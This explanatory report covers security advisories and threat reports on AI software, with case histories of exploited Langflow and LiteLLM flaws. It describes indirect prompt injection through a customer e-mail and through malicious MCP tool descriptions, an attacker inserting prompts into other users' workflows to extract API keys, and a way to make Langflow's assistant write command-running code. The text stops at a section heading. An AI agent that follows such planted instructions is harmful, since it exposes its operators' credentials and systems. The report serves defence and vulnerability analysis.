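# Attacks on AI software: what security advisories and threat reports show, and what they imply for defence

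## What is an AI-related vulnerability, and who reports it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the owner did not permit, such as reading a private file or running commands on the machine. AI systems have such flaws because they consist largely of ordinary software. A large language model (LLM), the component that takes in and produces text, runs alongside web servers, databases, configuration files and access keys, and an attacker can start from any of them. A smaller group of flaws exists only because a program acts on what a model writes.

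The public learns about flaws in AI software and attacks on it mainly from security advisories and threat reports. In a security advisory, a software maker, researcher or agency describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. In a threat report, a security firm or agency describes what it saw attackers do. Most of these firms sell defences against the attacks they describe, so readers have reason to separate what a firm observed from what it concluded.

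### One request through a deployment

Suppose an employee asks a company's in-house assistant which of last month's invoices are unpaid and whether it could send those customers a reminder. The request first reaches the application (the chat window and the program behind it). The application holds the employee's login session and, usually, a password for its own database.

The application passes the request to a workflow that the company's developers built in an agent-building framework, such as Langflow or Flowise, which joins models, prompts and tools into one program. Such a program is an AI agent if its model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which an agent must also keep state from one turn to the next and form plans. A framework needs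 a credential for everything its workflows access, so one installation may store model provider keys, database passwords and cloud account tokens together.

The next piece of software is the model gateway, a server such as LiteLLM that forwards an organisation's requests to model providers. The gateway stores the company's API keys, the secret strings that programs send in place of a username and password, often for several providers. The company's applications use separate keys that work only at the gateway, so they don't each need a copy of the provider's key. Wiz, a cloud security firm, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), though Wiz's customers are not a sample of all companies.

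The model may run at the provider, which uses the key to identify and bill the caller. It may instead run on the company's own model server, with software such as Ollama. Such a server may require no key unless the operator puts a login in front of it.

The model needs the accounts to answer the question about invoices, so it returns a request to use a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to external tools and data. The MCP server for the accounts holds a database credential, and the one for e-mail holds a token that lets it send messages in the company's name. The servers' results go back to the model, which writes the reply.

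By this point the model has read more than the employee's words, possibly including a customer's e-mail. If that e-mail contains instructions and the model follows them, the customer has carried out a prompt injection. Security researchers call the injection indirect when, as here, the instructions are in material the model reads. Attackers can also use the tools themselves. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, and the agent cannot distinguish this server from a legitimate one.

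### Flaws in AI software, flaws that need a model, and attacks that use AI

A journalist could call both a missing login check in the gateway and an injection through the customer's e-mail "AI vulnerabilities", but they have different causes and need different repairs. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds in a preprint, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as "a software vulnerability triggered by the action of LLMs". An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability also occurs in a system that incorporates a language model, but the model's action does not trigger it. A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the attack still works without the model in the chain of events.

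CVE-2024-6587 in LiteLLM is an example of the ecosystem class. It is a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send network requests to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker sets the destination directly through a parameter, so the attack needs no model output. CVE-2024-12911 in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, is an in-the-loop flaw. A model turns a question into a database query, and the program runs the query as written. An attacker who can get the model to write a malicious query can create files on the machine.

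Ma and colleagues started from 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, all on the target list of Huntr, a platform that pays for the discovery of flaws in AI software. Five researchers read the records by hand. They judged 2,772 to have nothing to do with language models and put 75 in the ecosystem class, which left 41 in-the-loop flaws. In 27 of these, a program executes code or queries that the model generated. In seven more, the attack depends on the model choosing a tool or filling in its arguments, and in the last seven a program displays or parses the model's output unsafely.

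The figure of 41 is conservative because it excludes any case with insufficient evidence. The figure of 75 is less firm, because a broader definition of an LLM-integrated system would move many more ordinary flaws into that class. Either way, very few of the flaws in components from an AI list needed a model.

A flaw's class also affects how it is repaired. The LlamaIndex developers fixed their flaw by making the database block the dangerous operation. Ma and colleagues tested an automated repair tool on the same flaw, and its patch instead searched the model's query for forbidden words, so it rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". Across the dataset, correct patches changed a median of 43 lines for in-the-loop flaws and 14 for ecosystem flaws.

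In-the-loop flaws also occur outside AI products. In the enterprise edition of GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing includes this flaw, CVE-2024-3303, under CWE-1427, the official weakness class for prompts in which a model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. A study that starts from a list of AI components can easily miss such a case.

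Other researchers define AI vulnerabilities differently, which changes the counts, so any total needs to be given with its definition. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort public vulnerability records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) starts from 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that explicitly mention LLM components. Requiring a mention is a much weaker condition than requiring that the component be necessary to the attack.

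People also disagree about whether a model can have a vulnerability at all. In October 2025 a working group reported to the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the public numbering of software flaws, that most issues arise in applications of AI models and few in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and software, goes further, arguing that a model manipulated by an adversarial query is performing inference as designed, much as a database works as designed during an SQL injection. On this view, any CVE belongs to the application that failed to control access. The comparison is imperfect because an application can reliably keep commands and data apart when it queries a database, but no equally reliable method exists for a prompt. Still, the argument explains why vulnerability records describe frameworks, gateways and libraries far more often than models.

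Using AI in an attack is different from attacking AI software. A criminal who drafts phishing e-mails with a chatbot exploits no flaw in the chatbot's software, and Chu leaves such misuse, along with malware writing, to a different literature. The two overlap when someone uses an AI agent to attack a vulnerable gateway, but the classification of the gateway's flaw doesn't depend on the attacker's tool.

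### From discovery to advisory

Flaws are reported by academics, bounty hunters, the maker's own engineers and, increasingly, people using AI tools. The finder normally tells the maker privately, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn of the flaw. At this stage the report is only a claim, and many claims are wrong. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings in AI-assisted reports. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted finders to supply a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), together with tests and a proposed patch where possible.

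Companies that run AI systems can also report threats to the US government. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a playbook on how to report AI security threats and share information about them, including vulnerabilities and ongoing attacks (Axios, *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025).

When a software maker releases a fix, it acknowledges a flaw and claims that the new version removes it. That claim can be wrong, or the fix may block only some of the ways to exploit the flaw. The advisory identifies the versions users should stop using, but it also helps attackers find the flaw. After a March 2026 advisory for Langflow, the cloud security firm Sysdig saw the first exploitation attempts within 20 hours, although nobody had published exploit code, according to Help Net Security.

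### The number and the score

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one known flaw. The CVE Program, which CISA sponsors and the non-profit MITRE runs, delegates assigning these identifiers to numbering authorities. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, these authorities may be software vendors, open-source projects, coordination centres, bounty services or research groups. An authority can reserve an identifier before it publishes anything, so the identifier often exists before the advisory.

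A CVE number means that a flaw has an agreed name and a public description. It does not rank the flaw, as Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said at the CVE Program forum. Under guidance for a CVE Program pilot that would make frontier AI researchers numbering authorities, any public disclosure that meets the criteria should receive a CVE, whatever its severity. A rising count is therefore poor evidence of rising danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and a forecast of 70,135 for 2026 by the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin. Gamblin told the July forum that part of the growth reflects more organisations identifying and reporting flaws.

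The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to act first, and how much an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. A score estimates how bad exploitation would be and is not evidence that it has happened.

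The US standards institute NIST used to add its own score to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, it stopped routinely scoring CVEs that the numbering authority had already scored (NIST, 2026). A software maker can be the numbering authority for its own products, so the only score on a record may now come from the company whose product has the flaw.

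This unevenness also affects comparisons between classes of flaw. Ma and colleagues report that 21 of their 41 in-the-loop flaws (51.2%) rate as critical. The preprint gives the gap over ecosystem flaws as 15.5 percentage points in its abstract and 28.8 in its body. In-the-loop flaws probably tend to be severe, since so many of them lead to code execution, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

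### Observed exploitation and the KEV listing

Evidence that someone has used a flaw comes from outside the advisory process. Much of it comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to record how attackers behave. A honeypot can capture the time of an attack, the address it came from, the request the attacker sent, the commands that followed and any malware left behind. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so its owner can treat almost any visit as suspect. The owner gets a record of attempts and methods. However, a honeypot has no customer data to lose and no real network to move into, and its records do not show how many real systems were compromised by the same technique.

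An incident report starts from a real victim. Investigators work through logs and affected machines to establish how the intruder got in, which credentials they took and what they reached with them. In March 2026, for example, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner from the firm Aqua Security. Help Net Security listed the malicious release, the altered version tags and the tainted images, and pointed to a likely link with compromised LiteLLM packages soon afterwards. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security added that organisations had reported related compromises to it and that, as far as it knew at the time, no data had left them. A decoy system could not have shown whether real organisations had lost data. The weakness of incident reports is that they depend on a victim who noticed the attack and was willing to talk about it.

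CISA collects evidence of exploitation in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which it started in November 2021. CISA sets three conditions for a listing:

- The flaw has a CVE number, which leaves out an intruder who simply logs in with a stolen key.
- Reliable evidence exists that someone has exploited the flaw in the wild.
- Affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing the maker's update or removing a product that its maker no longer supports.

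The second condition is broader than the catalogue's name suggests, because CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation. It classes an attack on a honeypot as an attempt even if the attacker's code runs, because the attacker obtains no real information from the target. Scanning, security research and publishing a proof of concept do not count, and neither does how easy the flaw is to exploit. A KEV listing therefore means that someone made a real attempt to exploit the flaw on a system without the owner's permission, but there may be no known victim.

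CISA gets the evidence from researchers, vendors and partners, and from subscription threat-intelligence services, whose data include honeypot detections, according to SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. In May 2026 CISA opened a web form for outsiders to nominate flaws, with the same three conditions. Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers* noted earlier criticism that the agency was slow to add flaws already under attack, so the absence of a listing is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting a flaw. US federal civilian agencies must also act on listed flaws, under rules revised in June 2026 (CISA, 2026).

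## Why has Langflow been exploited repeatedly?

Langflow is a framework for building agents by connecting ready-made components on a visual canvas. IBM owns the open-source project and publishes security bulletins for it. Only one Langflow flaw had a record of exploitation before 2026, but twelve did by mid-August 2026, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks* by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity. They work for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities and keeps its own catalogue of them. CISA had listed six of the twelve in its KEV catalogue by then. VulnCheck began running Langflow decoys in 2026, so part of the increase may come from closer observation.

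Langflow has been exploited repeatedly largely because it is designed to run Python code that its users supply, and several parts of the server can start that code. The developers kept securing one of these parts while another stayed open to attack. Until July 2026, the default settings also let strangers act as administrators. The keys stored on Langflow servers made them worth attacking.

### The record from May 2025 to October 2026

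Most of the flaws in the table concern an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts one kind of request. "Network access" means that the attacker only has to reach the server, without an account. The KEV dates come from Reiter and colleagues.

| Date | Flaw | Cause | Access needed | Fixed in | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | An endpoint for checking code ran the code and required no login | Network access | 1.3.0 | KEV 5 May 2025; botnets, including Flodrix |
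| March 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 | A public endpoint ran code contained in workflows that callers sent | Network access | 1.9.0 | Sysdig's decoys, 18 March; KEV 25 March |
| May 2026 | CVE-2025-34291 | The server did not properly check which website a request came from | A logged-in user opens the attacker's web page | Later than 1.6.9 | VulnCheck's catalogue, 23 January; KEV 21 May |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-5027 | An upload could write files outside its intended folder | Network access, on a decoy with automatic login | Later than 1.6.9 | VulnCheck's decoys, from May; not in KEV by mid-August |
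| July 2026 | CVE-2026-55255 | The server did not check who owned a workflow before running it | Any user account | 1.9.2 | Sysdig, 25 June; KEV 7 July |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gave any caller an administrator's token, which opened the code-checking endpoint | Network access | 1.10.1 | KEV 4 August |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-33497 | The endpoint for profile pictures could return other files | Network access | 1.7.1 | Matching requests from 275 addresses, 19–31 August |
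| September 2026 | CVE-2026-17627 | Voice mode did not check whether a user had permission to open a workflow | Any user account | 1.10.3 | Disclosure only |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-93674 | The server ran code while importing it | Network access | Later than 1.12.2 | Not in KEV at disclosure |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Faulty authentication; execution of an attacker's code | Network access | 1.13.0 | Disclosure only |

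CISA added its sixth listing, CVE-2026-0770, on 21 July 2026. The flaw means Langflow can load functions from an untrusted source. On 1 September, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768 to run Python code without an account. On 18 October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described attempts to exploit a critical code-execution flaw.

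The evidence of exploitation is stronger for some flaws than for others. CISA cited active exploitation of CVE-2026-9198, but The Hacker News found no details of how attackers were using it. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from the security firm CrowdSec, counted the addresses that sent requests matching an attack on that flaw, but the count does not show how many servers returned a file. An attacker who succeeds can read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens and can keep using it after the update, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key after upgrading.

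### How a shared chatbot could run a stranger's code

CVE-2026-33017 shows most clearly why Langflow is difficult to secure. A Langflow workflow is a text document that lists components and the connections between them, and each component contains Python code. The server runs this code when it builds the workflow, before anyone has typed a message. Langflow did not isolate the code from the rest of the server, so the code could read and change anything the server process could.

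Users can make a workflow public and share a link to it, for example to publish a chatbot. When a visitor without an account opens the link, their browser asks the server to build the workflow. The server should use the version the owner saved, but if the request contained a complete workflow definition, the server built that instead. This option let logged-in users test changes before saving them. The public endpoint accepted it too, so a stranger could send a workflow containing any Python code and the server would run it.

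The attacker needed the identifier of a public workflow on the server, which people can find in shared links. On a default installation, the attacker could instead create a public workflow and attack through it. GitHub's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), explains that Langflow had automatic login switched on by default and gave any caller an administrator's token, which was enough to create the workflow. None of these steps involves a language model, so Ma and colleagues would class the flaw as an ecosystem vulnerability.

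### Why a login could not repair it

Aviral Srivastava discovered CVE-2026-33017 by starting from the fix for CVE-2025-3248. He wrote on HackerNoon that he begins an audit with flaws developers have already fixed, then looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The earlier flaw was in an endpoint that ran a component's code while checking whether it was valid. Langflow's developers fixed it by requiring a login.

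Srivastava then compared the two endpoints that build workflows, only one of which required a login. Both accepted a workflow definition from the caller and passed it along the same code path to the Python function that had run the attacker's code in CVE-2025-3248.

Requiring a login on the public endpoint would have stopped strangers from sending code, but it would also have shut out the visitors the endpoint is meant for. Srivastava therefore recommended that the endpoint stop accepting definitions, so that visitors could run only what the owner had saved. The developers had to fix CVE-2026-33017 by restricting which code could run, whereas restricting who could run it had been enough for CVE-2025-3248.

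Srivastava reported the flaw on 25 February 2026. The maintainers answered on 10 March and merged a fix the same day, then closed the advisory without publishing it. He objected that without a CVE number, users would get no automatic alerts and other projects could not track the problem. The maintainers reopened the advisory and published it on 16 March. One of them told him that the security process was new to them.

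### Which version contains the fix

The first version with an effective fix is 1.9.0, although several public records named an earlier one. On 17 March, GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) listed versions up to 1.8.1 as affected but gave no patched version. Langflow's release notes then said 1.8.2 contained a fix, and the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database also treated that version as safe. The maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the first patched version, but no stable release of it was available yet.

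In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security firm JFrog, resolved the contradiction by testing 1.8.2. They searched its code changes and could not find the fix, and the public proof of concept worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image. The maintainers confirmed that 1.8.2 was vulnerable, and GitHub has listed it as the last affected version since 26 March. Articles that give 1.8.1 as the last affected version, such as the one in The Hacker News, follow the earlier record.

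The stable release of 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec. That was six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies and five weeks after the developers merged the fix into publicly readable code. In the meantime, an organisation that had promptly installed 1.8.2 was still exposed. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended replacing Langflow with a development build, on which the proof of concept failed.

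### What Sysdig's decoys recorded

Attacks began before the stable release. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig put honeypots running a vulnerable version of Langflow online at several cloud providers and in several regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) covers the first 48 hours after the advisory, when attacks came from six IP addresses.

GitHub published the advisory in its database at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attempt reached a decoy at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. Attempts from three more IP addresses followed within 35 minutes. All four addresses sent the same code, which only tested whether the server would run it. The requests looked like they came from Nuclei, an open-source scanner for known flaws. The official Nuclei collection had no test for this flaw, so Sysdig thinks someone had written one privately.

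Attackers at the other two addresses used custom scripts. An attacker at one address listed files and tried to download another program. At 20:55, about five hours after the first attempt, an attacker at the other address copied the server's environment variables. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and on a Langflow server they often include credentials. The same attacker also searched for databases and configuration files and read the secrets in them.

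The six addresses may represent only two groups of attackers. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled the four scanning addresses. The two addresses with custom scripts sent data to the same server, which suggests another single operator or a shared set of tools. Sysdig gives neither the number of decoys nor any example of a compromised organisation. It sells monitoring software that detects this kind of activity, and it recommends such monitoring in the same article.

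The 20-hour figure also depends on when the count starts. The advisory had been public in Langflow's repository since 16 March, a day before GitHub added it to the database. The decoys went online only after the database entry, so they could not have recorded an earlier attack.

GitHub's record of 17 March already contained a working proof of concept, including the request to send, so Sysdig's statement that no public exploit existed at the time is true only of separate exploit repositories. The attackers may have had little to invent, which makes the episode weak evidence of their skill. It is better evidence of their speed, and the source of the exploit makes no difference to an operator who has to install an update.

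### Fixes that left another way in

CVE-2026-33017 was one of several flaws found near an earlier fix. Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security firm Rubrik, reported that the public build endpoint accepted Python code inside a workflow, which is also the cause of CVE-2026-33017. Corgea's *Langflow* reproduces his advisory, numbered CVE-2026-48519. The vulnerability database OSV lists it as fixed in 1.9.2, two releases after 1.9.0. Lahav may have found a path that the fix in 1.9.0 missed, or he may have tested older code and reported the same flaw. In either case, 1.9.2 is a safer minimum version for this endpoint than 1.9.0.

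CVE-2026-9198 let attackers bypass the 2025 fix on default installations. The developers had added a login to the code-checking endpoint, but with automatic login switched on, the server gave an administrator's token to anyone who requested one. An attacker could use this token to run code through the endpoint, as in CVE-2025-3248. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) announced the fix on 2 July. Srivastava had described the token problem in his March advisory as a way to prepare the attack on the public endpoint.

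Langflow's file handling also needed repeated fixes. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33309 Langflow has an Arbitrary File Write (RCE) via v2 API* describes a way to bypass the patch for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-68478. That patch had not fixed the underlying problem in Langflow's storage code. The profile-picture endpoint behind CVE-2026-33497 was first repaired in version 1.7.1 and needed further hardening in 1.9.0.

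IBM described more such gaps in its bulletin of 21 August, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*. IBM calls one flaw "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". The developers had left a default setting out of the list of modes that require an API key, so when one optional MCP feature was switched on, the server treated callers without a key as the administrator. The bulletin also covers older build endpoints that were still reachable but lacked their replacement's ownership check, and a way to read files through the public build endpoint.

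Three days later, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* reported another flaw, in the endpoint through which other agents can call a Langflow agent. This endpoint lacked the guard against running code that Langflow's other public endpoints had. An attacker needed no account if the operator had enabled the feature and published an agent without authentication. Two other flaws in the bulletin let logged-in users bypass a setting that administrators use to forbid custom components.

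The September flaw was milder, and IBM rated it 4.9 out of 10. Voice mode checked a user's identity but not whether that user had permission to open the workflow. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by improper authorization due to missing access control* (2026), a user could read the description of someone else's workflow and insert messages into its history, but a separate check prevented the user from running it.

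More serious flaws followed in October. *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*, an entry in the catalogue of the scanning service Pentest-Tools, records CVE-2026-93674, which lets an attacker without an account run code. On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of which score 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that the flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that IBM offers no workaround. An operator who had updated in July to stop CVE-2026-9198 therefore had to update again in August and October.

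Exploiting one of the four October flaws, CVE-2026-110193, does require a model. A user with low privileges can get Langflow's built-in assistant to write a component containing operating-system commands and submit it to the server. This adds another route to the code execution that attackers had already achieved through ordinary requests.

Public fixes and reports of attacks draw researchers to a project, where they find flaws that nobody has yet looked for elsewhere, so this history does not prove that Langflow's code is worse than that of comparable frameworks. Still, several of the later flaws involved a danger the developers had already recognised. They had added a check, but the same action remained possible through another endpoint or under a default setting.

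### Why attackers keep returning

Langflow servers are often easy to reach because the product is designed to let users share workflows. Reiter and colleagues point to its public playground, where outsiders can try a workflow without installing anything or obtaining a key. The number of exposed servers is uncertain. Sysdig inferred a large number from Langflow's more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, but a star only shows that a user bookmarked the project. Reiter and colleagues searched the internet for active hosts and found hundreds that were still vulnerable.

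VulnCheck ran real Langflow installations as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful exploitation attempts through the flaws CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. One attacker can make thousands of attempts, so this total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The detailed histories of two decoys are more informative.

One decoy went online on 12 May 2026, running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login. By 20 May an attacker had entered through CVE-2026-5027. The attacker installed remote-access software and, on 30 May, ran a program that collected credentials for about 20 seconds and sent them out. Another attacker had entered a different decoy on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw from the previous year. That attacker started mining cryptocurrency in late May, turned off the machine's audit log in June and later used the server to look for more targets. Reiter and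 colleagues consider both attackers financially motivated.

Sysdig saw an operator combine two Langflow flaws in June, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). The operator mainly used CVE-2026-33017 and treated CVE-2026-55255 as a minor addition, although Sysdig gives the second a higher score. The operator used the second flaw to run other users' workflows and insert a prompt asking for their API keys. On a single server, an attacker who can already execute code gains nothing from this. But on a hosted service that isolates each customer's code, the flaw can let an attacker cross from one customer to another, because the service runs the victim's workflow with the victim's credentials.

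Attacks on a known flaw do not always succeed. The Hacker News reported that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who failed to exploit CVE-2026-33017 because of the target's restrictive configuration.

Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. In November 2026, social-media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) page still described attackers using that flaw to obtain AI keys, about a year and a half after CISA listed it. Ready-made tools now cover newer flaws too. Ferris (2026) reported in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* on 24 October that the security firm Rapid7 had added six Langflow modules to Metasploit, a toolkit used by both security testers and criminals. Five of the six exploit critical code-execution flaws.

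## Why do attackers go after model gateways?

A model gateway holds valuable keys by design, whereas a Langflow server holds them because of the workflows people build on it. An intruder who takes over a gateway gets the organisation's credentials for every model provider. They can also read the prompts and replies that pass through it, and may be able to use internal tools connected to it.

Most of the public evidence concerns LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI. Between May and September 2026, CISA added three LiteLLM flaws to its KEV catalogue, plus one in a web framework that LiteLLM depends on.

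### What an intruder gains

LiteLLM puts more than 100 model providers behind one interface, according to The Hacker News (2026). It gives applications and staff virtual keys instead of the provider keys, and a master key controls the whole installation.

The provider keys give direct access to paid accounts. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that one credential record often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrative rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, gives no data for "often", but any large user of these services needs such keys. The virtual keys are useful to a thief too. LiteLLM does not tie them to a network address by default, so they work from any machine that can reach the gateway.

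A commentator in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* considered the prompts and responses the crucial part of what a gateway holds, because an organisation can replace a stolen key but cannot take back a customer record that an employee pasted into a prompt. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that a LiteLLM server may also have permissions in the organisation's cloud account and connections to internal services through MCP. An intruder could use either to move further into the network.

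LiteLLM is also widespread. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, although automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of installations is far smaller. Some organisations run LiteLLM without choosing it, because other products include it. Red Hat, for example, issued updates for three versions of its OpenShift AI platform to fix one LiteLLM flaw, according to GCVE's vulnerability record (2026).

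### LiteLLM's flaws

All the flaws in the table are in LiteLLM except CVE-2026-48710, which is in Starlette, the framework LiteLLM uses to handle web requests.

| Flaw | Cause | Access needed | Fixed in | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The server copied the caller's key into a database query without separating it from the commands | Network access | 1.83.7 | Clark, 26 April; KEV by 11 May |
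| CVE-2026-42271 | A connection test ran commands that the caller supplied | Any LiteLLM key | 1.83.7 | KEV 8 June; Wiz's decoys |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Starlette did not properly check one line of the request | Network access | Starlette 1.0.1 | KEV 2 September |
| CVE-2026-47101 and two others | Faulty permission checks let a user become an administrator and run code | A low-privilege account | 1.83.14 | Disclosure only |
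| CVE-2026-59822 | The server treated a failed key check as an unrestricted login | Network access | 1.84.0 | Wiz's decoys; KEV 2 September |
| CVE-2026-35029 | An endpoint for changing settings did not check for administrator rights | Any account | 1.83.0 or 1.83.9 | Disclosure only |
| CVE-2026-59823 | A user could choose where the gateway sent its requests | Any account | 1.83.9 | Disclosure only |

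None of these attacks depends on what a model writes, so Ma and colleagues would put all of them in the ecosystem class.

### A database query before the login

LiteLLM checks a caller's key by looking it up in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the key directly into the text of the query, so a caller could send database commands in place of a key, a technique called SQL injection. The attacker needed no account because this lookup was the login check. The fix sends the key to the database as a separate value, so the database cannot run it as a command.

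Clark's team first saw an attack at 04:24 UTC on 26 April 2026, 36 hours after GitHub added the advisory to its global database and more than five days after the maintainers published it in their own repository. The Hacker News (2026) puts the delay at about 26 hours, which does not fit the times in Clark's record.

The attacker went straight to the tables that store virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment variables, and ignored the tables of users and teams. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker tried it again with LiteLLM's capitalisation. Clark concludes that the attacker either had read LiteLLM's database layout beforehand or had help from a language model. The layout is part of the public source code, so the attacker did not need inside knowledge.

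Clark saw nobody use a stolen key or create a new one afterwards, and describes the episode as a precise attempt without a confirmed compromise. CISA then added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, as Paganini (2026) reported on 11 May in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* counted two LiteLLM flaws under attack within a month, and this is evidently the earlier one.

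### A connection test that ran any command

The second case was CVE-2026-42271. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the software that uses them. The software connects to such a server by starting it with a command and exchanging messages with it directly. LiteLLM let users test this kind of connection before saving its settings, and the test had to start the server.

Two test endpoints took the command from the user's request and ran it with the gateway's own privileges. They required a valid LiteLLM key but did not check the user's role, so anyone with even the most limited key, whether an employee or a thief, could run any command on the server. Version 1.83.7 restricts the endpoints to administrators, according to Help Net Security. Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-3248 in much the same way, by restricting who could run the code. This kind of fix works only if every other check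 that keeps ordinary users from becoming administrators also works.

On 26 May researchers disclosed CVE-2026-48710, a flaw they named BadHost, which meant attackers no longer needed a key. Starlette up to version 1.0.0 did not correctly validate the Host header, the line in a web request that names the site the caller wants to reach. A caller could manipulate this line to get past LiteLLM's key check. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, confirmed on 1 June in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that an attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands without any credentials. It rates the combination 10.0. The flaws score 8.7 and 6.5 separately, so an operator who ranked them by their individual scores would have underestimated the danger. Horizon3.ai advises operators to update both LiteLLM and Starlette.

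Operators had about seven weeks to install LiteLLM 1.83.7, which fixed the command flaw, before CISA listed the flaw on 8 June. Horizon3.ai's timeline dates the release to 8 May, which would have left them only a month, but that is when the CVE record appeared. The Hacker News gives 19 April, which must be closer because Clark was already recommending the version on 27 April.

It is less certain how often attackers have used the two flaws together. In June Help Net Security found no public details of the attacks and no confirmation that they involved Starlette. In August Microsoft (2026) described a compromised LiteLLM server. It judged that the intruder had probably entered through the exposed gateway, in a way consistent with using both flaws. CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue on 2 September, but many other applications use Starlette, so the listing does not show that the attackers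 were targeting LiteLLM.

Attempts to exploit the command flaw itself have continued. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks, has recorded them on its honeypots since July and counted 167 connections on 7 November, according to GCVE. As with the Langflow decoys, the figure may include the same attacker more than once.

### A failed key check that granted access

LiteLLM can also act as a gateway to MCP servers, so an agent can reach all its tools through one address. Wiz discovered that this part of LiteLLM accepted callers without a valid key. Corgea traces the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to a header that could contain either a LiteLLM key, which LiteLLM had to check, or a token for another service, which LiteLLM was supposed to pass on.

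If a caller sent text that was not a valid LiteLLM key, the server could treat it as a token for another service and replace the failed check with an empty authorisation record. That record contained no restrictions, so any text, even a single character, could give the caller full access to the MCP functions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an attacker could list the organisation's tools, call them and reach the services behind them.

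Unlike stealing provider keys, this attack gives access to the systems connected to the gateway. If an organisation has connected its code repository or customer database, the attacker can use that connection without learning its password. Wiz saw requests with one-character tokens on its decoys, but the example it publishes is only a request for a list of available models. This is evidence that attackers were testing the flaw, but weaker evidence that they used it to operate tools.

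### Ordinary users with administrators' powers

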